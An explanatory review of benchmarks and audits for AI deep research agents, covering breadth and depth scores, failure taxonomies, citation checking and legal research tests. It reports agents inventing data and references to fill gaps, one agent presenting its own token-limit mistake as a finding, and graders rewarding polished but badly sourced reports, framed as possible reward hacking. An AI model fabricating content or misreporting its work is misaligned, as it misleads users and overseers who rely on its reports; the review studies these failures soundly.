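| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% | 5,300 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% | 1,700 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% | 5,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% | 4,400 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.1% | 40.0% | 54.1% | 9,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.0% | 30.4% | 34.8% | 600 |

Grok came second with reports a third as long as Claude's. Perplexity's agent wrote five times as much as Grok but covered less. GPT-5.6 Sol, which led on LifeSearch, came fifth.

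Claude Opus 5 may have had an advantage because another Claude model chose the facts and wrote the questions. Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten of the cases from the same starting articles. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok fell from 5.6 to 2.6 points.

A perfect score isn't a sensible target, because most of the rubrics concern facts three steps away from the topic. A good history of roguelikes, for example, could easily leave out seed values. The scores are more useful for comparing agents. Three experts rated 72 of the reports. Among reports on the same question, their ratings of overall quality had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the overall score, compared with 0.60 for the plain percentage of rubrics met.

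### Are the reports wide but shallow?

Depth and breadth are not scored on the same scale, so the fact that all 16 agents scored higher on depth doesn't necessarily contradict the complaint. In the small tree above, replacing the ranked averages with plain ones would lower the depth score from 62.5% to 45.3%, below the breadth score of 50%.

Weighting branches by rank has a stronger effect when there are ten. The best branch provides half of the depth score and the best three provide 88%, while each branch provides 10% of the breadth score. A report that covered three branches completely and ignored the other seven would score 30% for breadth and 88% for depth. The weighting could therefore explain the whole gap between the two scores. Huang and colleagues varied the weights slightly to check that the ranking of agents was stable, but they don't report depth scores calculated as plain averages.

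Under these formulas, a report that mentioned all ten directions and went no further would score about 60% for breadth and 25% for depth. No agent's average scores look like this, but individual reports can come close. On a question about the British television and film producer Lew Grade, Grok 4.5 scored 54% for breadth and 30% for depth. Perplexity's agent scored 27% and 55% on the same question, and the two overall scores were almost the same.

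An agent can also follow links without analysing what it finds. Its report could mention *Rogue*, permanent death and restored files in three unconnected sentences and meet all three rubrics. The depth score is therefore a poor measure of the strength of a report's evidence, the quality of its conclusions or how it handles conflicting sources.

### Failures in finished reports

A team at the phone maker OPPO tried to cover these other shortcomings too. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 1,000 reports and sorts the failures of 2025 agents into 14 types. Five language models proposed categories from failed work, and human experts helped refine them over three rounds.

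The most common type of failure, at 19% of failures, was invented content, such as unsupported data, methods or case studies that make a report look rigorous. Gathering too little outside information accounted for 16%, and a lack of analytical depth for 11%. Limited scope accounted for only 0.9%, which supports the complaint that reports are wide but shallow. That figure is probably a little low, though, because some reports with incomplete coverage may have been counted under too little information.

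One task required a comparison of power technologies over their whole life cycle. MiroThinker's report named a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with random inputs to measure uncertainty, but gave no probability distributions, sampling procedure or confidence intervals. A standard framework for analysing a business environment appeared in a title without any accompanying analysis.

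The same task asked for interviews with five to eight industry experts, which no agent can conduct with a search tool. Another asked for a research paper with methodology and results sections and at least 30 peer-reviewed references. Requirements like these make invention more likely, so the 19% may be too high for ordinary questions. Even so, the agents should have reported what they couldn't do. Perplexity's agent planned an 11-chapter review of corrosion inhibitors but then couldn't get the bibliographic data. It kept the plan and filled the chapters with material it had generated itself.

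Invention was also common in the report-writing half of the trace study by Yu and colleagues. GPT-5 found these errors in 100 runs of each agent framework:

| Error | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the goal | 51 | 7 |
| Invented content to fill gaps | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored a conflict or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

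(A run can have several errors.)

Open Deep Research tended to lose track of the user's constraints and formatting instructions as it gathered material. Step Deep Research kept to the required structure but made up content where it lacked evidence. Because the frameworks used different models, the study can't show whether the model or the framework caused the difference.

Ignored conflicts between sources may be a bigger problem than the table suggests, because an agent can ignore a conflict only if it has found sources that disagree. In one task, the agent had to determine whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has a measurable effect on the surrounding region. It presented conflicting figures without reconciling them, although the answer depended on which were right.

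Yu and colleagues warn that neglected conflicts and invented content can compound each other. In Step Deep Research, 18 of the 23 runs with a neglected conflict (78%) also contained invented content, about the same as the 80% across all its runs, so the two errors look unrelated there. In Open Deep Research, nine of the ten runs with a neglected conflict contained invented content, compared with 25% overall, which suggests a connection, but ten runs are very few.

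### Too little reading

An agent that stops searching early can't connect facts it never found. Huang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 24 cases in two harnesses. Their own allowed limited searching in a fixed copy of Wikipedia, while LangChain's Open Deep Research searched the live web with a much larger budget.

| | Own harness | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 10 | 134 |
| Words per report | 1,437 | 7,130 |
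| Breadth | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Depth | 46.5% | 63.3% |
| Overall | 45.4% | 57.1% |

With the larger harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash's depth score rose by 17 points and its breadth score by only 6.5, so the model was evidently capable of deeper reports than it had written in the smaller one. On these 24 cases, this fairly cheap model came within two points of Claude Opus 5 and beat o3 Deep Research by five.

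The larger budget may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the second harness also supervised the research in several rounds and produced reports five times as long. It recorded 693 model calls per report, compared with 28 for the first harness, though the two count calls differently. About 92% of its model responses were summaries of web pages.

Extra reading can also be wasted. For a cultural history of the American restaurant chain Horn & Hardart, GLM 5.2 retrieved 112 Wikipedia pages and scored 29%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash retrieved 43 and scored 46% with a shorter report. Part of GLM's effort went to revisiting the same sources and expanding on background.

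Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also found that shallow analysis was more common where agents had gathered too little information, and concluded that poor retrieval causes it. The correlation alone can't establish this, since a weak model might both search and reason badly. But given the DeepSeek result as well, too little reading is the best-supported explanation for missing links. This explanation is less convincing for unresolved conflicts, because an agent that reads more will also find more sources that disagree.

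### Facts lost between reading and writing

Agents leave out much of what they find. Huang and colleagues scored the material that seven models had retrieved for 24 cases, then scored the finished reports in the same way. Of the facts that the retrieved material fully covered, 47% were no longer fully covered in the reports. The models were much more likely to keep facts close to the main topic:

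| Model | Kept, one step away | Kept, two steps away | Kept, three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 88% | 63% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 50% | 33% |
| GLM 5.2 | 84% | 50% | 30% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 66% | 29% | 16% |

All seven models kept the outline of a topic but dropped much of the detail. This is better evidence for the "wide but shallow" complaint than the depth scores, because it doesn't depend on the ranked weights.

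Some of the omissions were surely good editing. The questions often call for an interpretation instead of a list, and a report that repeated everything its author had read would be hard to read. The percentages don't show whether an omitted fact was trivial or essential to the argument, as the previous habits of the new bus passengers were.

The agents miss more when reading than they leave out when writing. GLM 5.2 gathered the best material, but even a report containing all of it would have scored only 55% for breadth and 58% for depth. No model lost more than 19 points on either measure when writing its report. A perfect score is unrealistic, so the gap to 100% overstates how much more the agents should have found, but the losses in writing are still clearly smaller.

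A length limit explains some of the loss. When Huang and colleagues asked for 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by almost half and its overall score fell from 49% to 43%. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote reports of nearly the same length and scored 38%, so the models also differ in how well they use the space.

Yu and colleagues recommend doing the research, reconciling the sources and writing the report in separate stages, with checks that could catch an error before it spreads. This seems sensible, particularly when sources conflict, but they didn't test it.

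### Training that rewards fluent reports

Developers train models partly on grades, and a grader may prefer a polished report to a careful one. Results from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show how this could happen. They graded the reports with DeepResearch Bench's quality measure and separately counted failures in the writing stage, which include invented content, padding and poor structure. They published the counts as scores on a curved scale. Converted back, they look like this for five of the systems:

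| System | Quality score (out of 100) | Writing failures in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 51.0 | 29 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.3 | 87 |
| o3 Deep Research | 46.3 | 71 |
| WebThinker | 41.1 | 94 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.1 | 69 |

Kimi K2 had the second-highest quality score of all the systems despite 87 writing failures. Among the four open-source models, WebThinker had the best quality score and the most failures, while Tongyi DeepResearch had the worst score and the fewest failures. Gemini did well on both measures, but the grader scored every report against a reference that Gemini wrote.

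A model trained to maximise this quality score would have little reason to stop inventing content. Such training is a plausible cause of the failures, but this explanation is untested, and the score alone doesn't show that any developer trained a model this way. Testing it would require training two copies of a model, one on overall quality and the other on how well it handles evidence, and then comparing their reports. Yu and colleagues suggest rewarding evidence coverage and intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer, but they ran no training experiment.

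### Lack of expertise

An expert knows which finding is surprising and which is probably a mistake. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models for this kind of judgment by giving them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Several of these tasks need the same skills as deep research, though they are not standard deep research tasks.

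In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

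In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, even though it had all the data needed to detect the mistake. An experienced researcher would probably have been suspicious of so many empty answers and checked the settings.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to review its own draft may not help much.

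Evidence from machine learning also suggests that agents struggle to produce new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's performance gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result based on a single technique. A deep research report rarely needs such an invention, but it does need a conclusion that is in none of its sources, and that also takes a new idea, though a smaller one.

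A model that lacks expertise may be missing knowledge of a field or the judgment to use it. Better sources might help with missing knowledge, but poor judgment needs a different remedy. Epoch's tests point more towards poor judgment. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The examples contained the information the model needed, but it didn't work out from them what to leave out.

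## Whether the cited sources support the claims

"Citation accuracy" can refer to any of four questions. Does the source exist? Does it support the claim? Is it reliable? Did the report leave out anything important? Take an invented report on free buses with ten claims and one citation for each:

| Claim | Cited source | Exists | Supports the claim | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bus trips rose by 22% | City's evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
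| 2. Car traffic in the centre fell by 5% | City's evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Car traffic in the whole city fell by 10% | Newspaper | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Car traffic in the Harbour district rose by 14% | City's evaluation | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Free travel costs €4 million a year | City budget | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Passengers are happier | Bus company's press release | Yes | Yes | No |
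| 7. Buses are more punctual | Bus company's press release | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8. A second city abolished fares in 2018 | Second city's website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. The second city bought 40 new buses | National population tables | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10. Traffic keeps falling for ten years | Invented journal article | No | No | No |

The report scores 90% for existence, 70% for support and 60% for reliability. Suppose experts measure omissions by listing five facts that a good answer needs: the rise in bus trips, the annual cost, the 3% fall in car traffic, the second city's unchanged traffic and the higher parking prices. The report contains only the first two, so it scores 40%.

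Support is also different from truth. Claim 3 is false even though its source supports it. The source for claim 9 doesn't mention buses, but the claim may well be true. *CompareDR* (2026) therefore has an LLM judge give two verdicts on each claim, one based on the cited source alone and one based on all the evidence. A source that the judge can't open doesn't count as contradicting the claim.

Studies differ in which of these questions they address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checks whether cited URLs exist, which earlier benchmarks of deep research agents had not done. *ReportBench* (2025) distinguishes invented references from real ones that a report misrepresents, and gives an example of a link that Gemini 2.5 Pro made up. *DEER* also scores the reliability of each reference.

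### How to audit a claim

A claim-level audit splits a report into claims and checks each one against the evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to three open-source multi-agent systems. In these systems, a searcher condenses the search results, a researcher turns them into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

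Suppose the orchestrator receives two notes about free buses:

```
Car traffic fell by 3%. [4]
Bus trips rose by 22%. [7]
```

It then writes, "Bus trips rose by 22%, but car traffic fell by only 3% [4]." After confirming that the sentence needs a citation, the LLM judge (GPT-5 mini) goes through these steps:

1. It collects every passage in the orchestrator's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. Here they do.
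2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the orchestrator has relied on uncited material. Here both notes have citations.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is a missing citation.
4. It keeps only the notes whose sources the sentence cites, and checks the support again. Here only the note on car traffic remains, so the sentence has insufficient citations.

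The sentence is correct, but a reader who opened source 4 would not find the bus figure. The same check would miss an error that the orchestrator took from the notes, because it treats the input as correct. To find where such an error began, Hirsch and colleagues repeat the check on the agent that wrote the notes, and so on back to the web pages.

Human annotators classified 50 sentences in the same way, and their final labels matched the automatic ones for 76%.

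Audits also differ in what they count. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and counts overstated or incomplete claims separately. *Thomson* (2026) credits an uncited claim if it follows from one the judge has already verified, whereas Hirsch and colleagues could mark the same claim as uncited. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore rarely comparable.

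### Where citations go wrong

Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent's output on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. The table gives the share of sentences with a mistake:

| Agent's work | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying snippets from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
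| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made few mistakes when they copied or summarised one document. AI-Q, the exception in the second row, summarises all the documents from a search together. Mismatches between claims and citations seem to arise mainly when agents combine sources, although the agents also ran on different models. TrajectoryKit used a small open model throughout, which may explain why its final reports were so poor.

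In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Many of AI-Q's bad citations are therefore record-keeping mistakes, which should be easier to fix than false claims.

Hirsch and colleagues made two simple changes that only modestly reduced the systems' many citation mistakes. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and gave it the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims that their cited sources supported rose by 5%, and citation precision rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, with no loss in report quality.

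A more radical approach is to settle the claims before writing any prose. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a system for statistical reports in which a program first builds a ledger that fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength. Another program writes the numerical content from the ledger, and the language model adds only short connecting paragraphs, so it can't change a figure or turn a weak result into a strong one.

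A ledger suits statistical results, which already exist as structured data. For a report based on web pages, a model would first have to extract the claims and could make mistakes in doing so. A ledger also doesn't improve the choice of sources.

### Audits of commercial products

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research products or modes, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each source supported each statement. The results date from August 27, 2025, so the products tested are now more than a year old.

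| Product | Statements per answer | Relevant statements | Relevant statements without support | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
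| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

A statement counts as unsupported if none of the sources listed with the answer supports it. The last column covers only the citations in an answer, and Perplexity's agent gave only about one citation for every five statements.

The most alarming figures in this table deserve some suspicion. Gemini's 53.6% applies to only about three relevant statements per answer. Perplexity's answers contained about three accurate citations each, yet only about one supported relevant statement for every six answers. Both could be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant, such as introductions, which rarely need a source. For both GPT-5 modes, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100% although they have different denominators, which suggests an error in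 the calculation or the table. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, while the table gives 50.3%.

Sources that the researchers couldn't open may have raised the unsupported rates further. They excluded about 15% of the URLs, mostly because of paywalls or missing pages, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would appear unsupported.

An independent evaluation called FACT gives some support to the figure for OpenAI's citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that citation accuracy in FACT ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. So roughly one in twenty to one in five citations from the better products of 2025 did not support their claims.

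DeepTRACE also includes a rough test of omissions. For 168 questions on debated subjects, it measured how often an answer presented only one side. The rates for the six products in the table ranged from 55% to 95%. But the questions were leading, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. An agent that answers only what the user asked will look one-sided, even if it has read the opposing arguments.

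A newer audit covers a narrower kind of report. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), from November, checked 77,272 claims in 1,440 memos by four agents:

| Agent | Verified | Partially verified | Unverified | Refuted | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 47.4% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek | 45.8% | 35.5% | 7.9% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen | 44.0% | 37.4% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 10.6% |
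| Claude | 37.3% | 42.5% | 10.6% | 1.3% | 8.4% |

Refuted claims were rare, but the memos were long enough that Codex averaged just over one per memo and the other agents about 0.6. Most of these claims contained a wrong number, which could matter a lot to an investor. The large share of partially verified claims may be a bigger problem, because someone has to find out which part lacks support.

Longer research may make an agent's individual citations less dependable, even though more searching can improve its coverage. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of 14 models in which the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

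### Good grades for badly sourced reports

An overall grade can hide citation errors, just as it hid Kimi K2's writing failures. In *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), which tests reports based on both text and images, many models from different families scored fairly high on the report itself but much lower on their citations, intermediate claims and final answer.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) gives examples of judges rewarding bad sourcing. One report on lifelong learning had no references but included details such as a "60.82% power reduction". Gemini, acting as the judge, wrote that the report's citations might be fictional but still gave it credit for being specific. In another case, DeepSeek-V3 chose a long report with diagrams, headings and a figure from a single blog over a report a quarter of its length that cited the official specification. The researchers selected these as failures, so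 they don't show how often judges make such mistakes.

### How reliable automatic checks are

A model can check the citations separately, but it also makes mistakes. Leung and colleagues tested eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. In one pair, the claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook, though relevant, defines it as an infinite sum.

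The judges had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 when deciding whether a source supports the claim. F1 combines precision and recall, here for the citations that the judge accepts. The differences between judges were small and could be due to chance, and the expensive models had no clear advantage.

A judge that accepts 75% of the good citations, and is right about 75% of the citations it accepts, has an F1 of 0.75. Only 18.4% of the citations in the test were good, so this judge would have accepted about 6% of the bad ones. In an ordinary report with 80 good citations and 20 bad ones, the same error rates would lead it to reject about 19 of the bad citations but also 20 of the good ones, so about half of its warnings would be false alarms. It would also put the report's citation accuracy at 61% instead of 80%.

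Other studies found much better agreement between judges and people. They often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), the small model GPT-4o mini reached 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority view of three annotators. The judge in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which scores legal citations for existence, fidelity and applicability, reached 0.82 against an expert. The citations in these studies may have been easier to judge than ones with planted errors. For DeepTRACE, GPT-5's decisions correlated moderately with human labels (0.62 on 100 checks), so DeepTRACE's figures are also uncertain.

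Models can disagree even about whether a source exists. *HALLMARK* (2026) asked three models to label 132 references, of which 80 were hallucinated and 52 were real papers that an earlier check had mislabelled. The models' overall agreement was only 0.24 on a similar scale. These were difficult cases, and a database lookup should settle many ordinary ones.

Lookups can also fail. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), only 12 of 20 sampled citations that an automatic checker had accepted as real were real. An LLM judge caught 57 of 73 fabricated citations (78%), and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. One person supplied all the human labels, so some apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

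*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a vote among judges with different standards has no link to the truth, and recommends measuring the judges' errors against labels known to be correct. Leung and colleagues' results support this. Six models helped label their test set, and when the models disagreed about factual support, each matched the human reviewer's final label only 43% to 67% of the time.

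Correct labels are hard to obtain for specialist claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested PhD-level specialists on claims with known answers, and the specialists were only 60.8% accurate without assistance. *DeepFact* therefore lets an automatic checker challenge a label by submitting evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the label.

### How much checking is left to the reader

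Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a careful reader now spends more effort tracing claims to source passages than reading the report. They propose measuring this effort, along with how many claims have a traceable source, whether the source supports them, and whether the report discloses conflicting evidence.

Checking every citation in an answer can take hours. The GPT-5 deep research answers in DeepTRACE averaged 141.6 statements with 1.4 citations each, or about 198 citations per answer. At two minutes per citation, that would take more than six and a half hours.

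Few readers will check every citation, and most don't need to. It makes more sense to check the claims that would change the conclusion, starting with numbers, and then a random sample of the rest. If one citation in five is bad, ten randomly chosen citations will all be good only about 11% of the time, so even a small sample will usually expose such a report. An automatic checker can help readers choose which citations to check first, but it may miss some bad ones.

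Opening a report's citations rarely reveals what the report left out. In the free-bus report, a real, reliable source supports claim 8, but the report doesn't mention that traffic in the second city stayed the same. Finding that out would probably require a new search.

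## Accuracy in legal research

A legal report can reach the wrong answer even if every case it cites is real and correctly described. A later court may have overruled one of the cases, or they may come from a state whose law doesn't apply. Agents have improved quickly at legal research, but on difficult questions about US law, even the best still miss something essential in almost half of their answers.

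### What a legal answer needs

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 413 questions. In one, a finance firm buys two refrigerated trailers and leases them to a haulage company in Virginia. Both trailers break down, and the manufacturer has gone bankrupt and won't honour its warranty. The agent has to work out whether the company can stop paying the finance firm.

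The live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) includes an example of an agent's answer about a company that leased trailers from a finance firm. According to the answer, the company has to keep paying. The deal is a "finance lease" under Virginia's law on leases because the company chose the trailers itself, the finance firm bought them only to lease them out, and the company saw the purchase contract before signing. The duty to pay therefore became irrevocable when the company accepted the trailers, and the finance firm is not responsible for defects. An agent that applied the ordinary law of sales could reach the opposite answer, even if its sources were genuine.

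A legal authority must come from the right jurisdiction and still be in force. Courts overrule earlier decisions and legislatures amend statutes, usually without changing the old text. Lawyers therefore use a citator, a database that records how later decisions have treated each case.

A court also has to be able to find the cited passage. In the citation "995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", 995 is the volume in a published series of federal decisions, the case begins on page 348, and pages 352–53 support the point. The brackets give the court and the year. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which this reference is attached to the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, although the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Checking only that the reference leads to a real case would not reveal the error. A federal court in Ohio warned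 one lawyer that it would disregard case citations without page numbers.

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake with a check:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation in a database |
| The case doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator |
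| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Only the first check is free and nearly automatic. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. CourtListener's lookup service compares citations with more than 18 million in the database. Commercial citators require a subscription, and the project is still building a free one.

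### Specialist tools in 2024

The best-known figures on legal hallucinations are now more than two years old. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate the American market. Both promoted retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for hallucinations, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

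The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them publicly before the test, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The tests ran from March to May 2024:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
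|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated almost as often as it gave an accurate answer. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often had no answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to include a false statement. GPT-4, which had no search tool, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools.

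Under this definition, an answer can cite a real case and still be a hallucination. Lexis+ AI described a standard for judging abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real decision that still stood, but that decision described the older, overruled case. Westlaw's tool reported that the Supreme Court of Nebraska had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which is legally impossible. It also attributed a defendant's argument to the federal appeals court that had rejected it.

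Magesh and colleagues explain why retrieval is especially hard in law. Search tools usually look for text that resembles the question, but a passage that matches well can come from the wrong state or decade. Judges also spend pages describing arguments and earlier rulings that they then reject, so an extract can contradict what the court decided.

People still quote the 17% to 33% range as if it described current products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), for example, cites it in the present tense. Models have since improved by several generations, and an agent can now open a case, find that it relies on an older case, and search for what happened to the older one. The 2025 Vals study and the 2026 benchmarks do not include the three products, so it is unclear how much those products have improved.

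### Specialist products, ChatGPT and lawyers

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, with reference answers and sources. Vals AI dropped one question because it contained an error. The lawyers came from a US firm and could use any resource except generative AI.

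Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people graded each one, and the overall score was

score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × authoritativeness + 0.1 × appropriateness

Accuracy means the answer is correct and contains nothing false. Authoritativeness means it cites relevant, valid sources, and appropriateness means a lawyer could pass it on to a colleague or client without changes.

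The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the average of the specialist products. It trailed them by six points on authoritativeness, which lowered its overall score by 2.4 points. Vals AI concludes that access to proprietary databases makes a real difference, even when they contain mostly public material. That is plausible, but the specialist products also differ from ChatGPT in their models and instructions, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

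ChatGPT had better sources than the specialist products only for questions that depend on the newest information. It searches the open web by default, while specialist products often search only their own databases to keep their citations reliable. This restriction can improve most citations, but the databases may lack very recent material, such as guidance a regulator issued in the past week.

Fourteen questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these averaged 14 points lower than on the rest, although ChatGPT's were no lower. One question required a survey of all 50 states, and the tools and the lawyers all did badly on it. Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi summarised an incomplete secondary source, and ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers without authoritative sources. Fourteen questions are too few to show that ChatGPT is generally better at comparing jurisdictions.

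The lawyers' lower score is weak evidence that AI does better legal research than lawyers. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which left out more of what the reference answers contained, but they received fewer zeros. The lawyers could not ask follow-up questions, which they would normally do. They also scored higher than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, including some that required judgment or an understanding of context.

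Some of the margins Vals AI reports are inconsistent with its overall scores. It says the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions by an average of 31 points, and lost by an average of nine points when they lost. That would give them an overall lead of about 21 points, but the overall scores differ by only five to nine. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, so the overall scores are safer to use.

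LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are missing from the results, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals report declined to take part once it became a separate study. Vals AI also let participants withdraw before publication, which could make the published results look better than the market as a whole.

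As far as Vals AI knew, none of the specialist products used deep research when Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025. The study therefore compares products that search and give a fairly direct answer, and it can't show what a specialist database would add to a deep research agent. The questions also included the jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the harder steps.

### Complete answers to long questions

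Legal Research Bench, also from Vals AI, is much closer to deep research. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed its 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. Agents can search the web, search and read cases on CourtListener, open other pages, and query the documents they have collected. They have up to three hours per question, though 95% of runs finished within about 50 minutes.

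Each question has about nine rubrics, all of which a correct answer must meet. An answer also fails if any web address it cites is invalid or doesn't lead to the authority named. This strict pass rate is much lower than the partial-credit score, which is the weighted share of rubrics met. Drozdov and colleagues tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026, including these:

| Model | Fully correct | Partial credit | Fully correct without tools | Tool calls |
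|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 82.7% | 3.4% | 45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 112 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 94 |

Claude Opus 4.8 would get only 23% of the questions fully right if it had an independent 85% chance of meeting each of nine rubrics. It actually got nearly twice that share fully right, so its mistakes were concentrated in some of the questions.

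The missing items were often important. Across the thirteen models, 41% of the failures involved a rubric with the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every rubric and failed only because of a bad link. A lawyer could fix most of those answers in minutes, but only after noticing the problem.

Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 63% of the available credit but got only 8.7% of the questions fully right. It can evidently recall a good deal of law but needs research for the details. The version without tools also had to answer in a single step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

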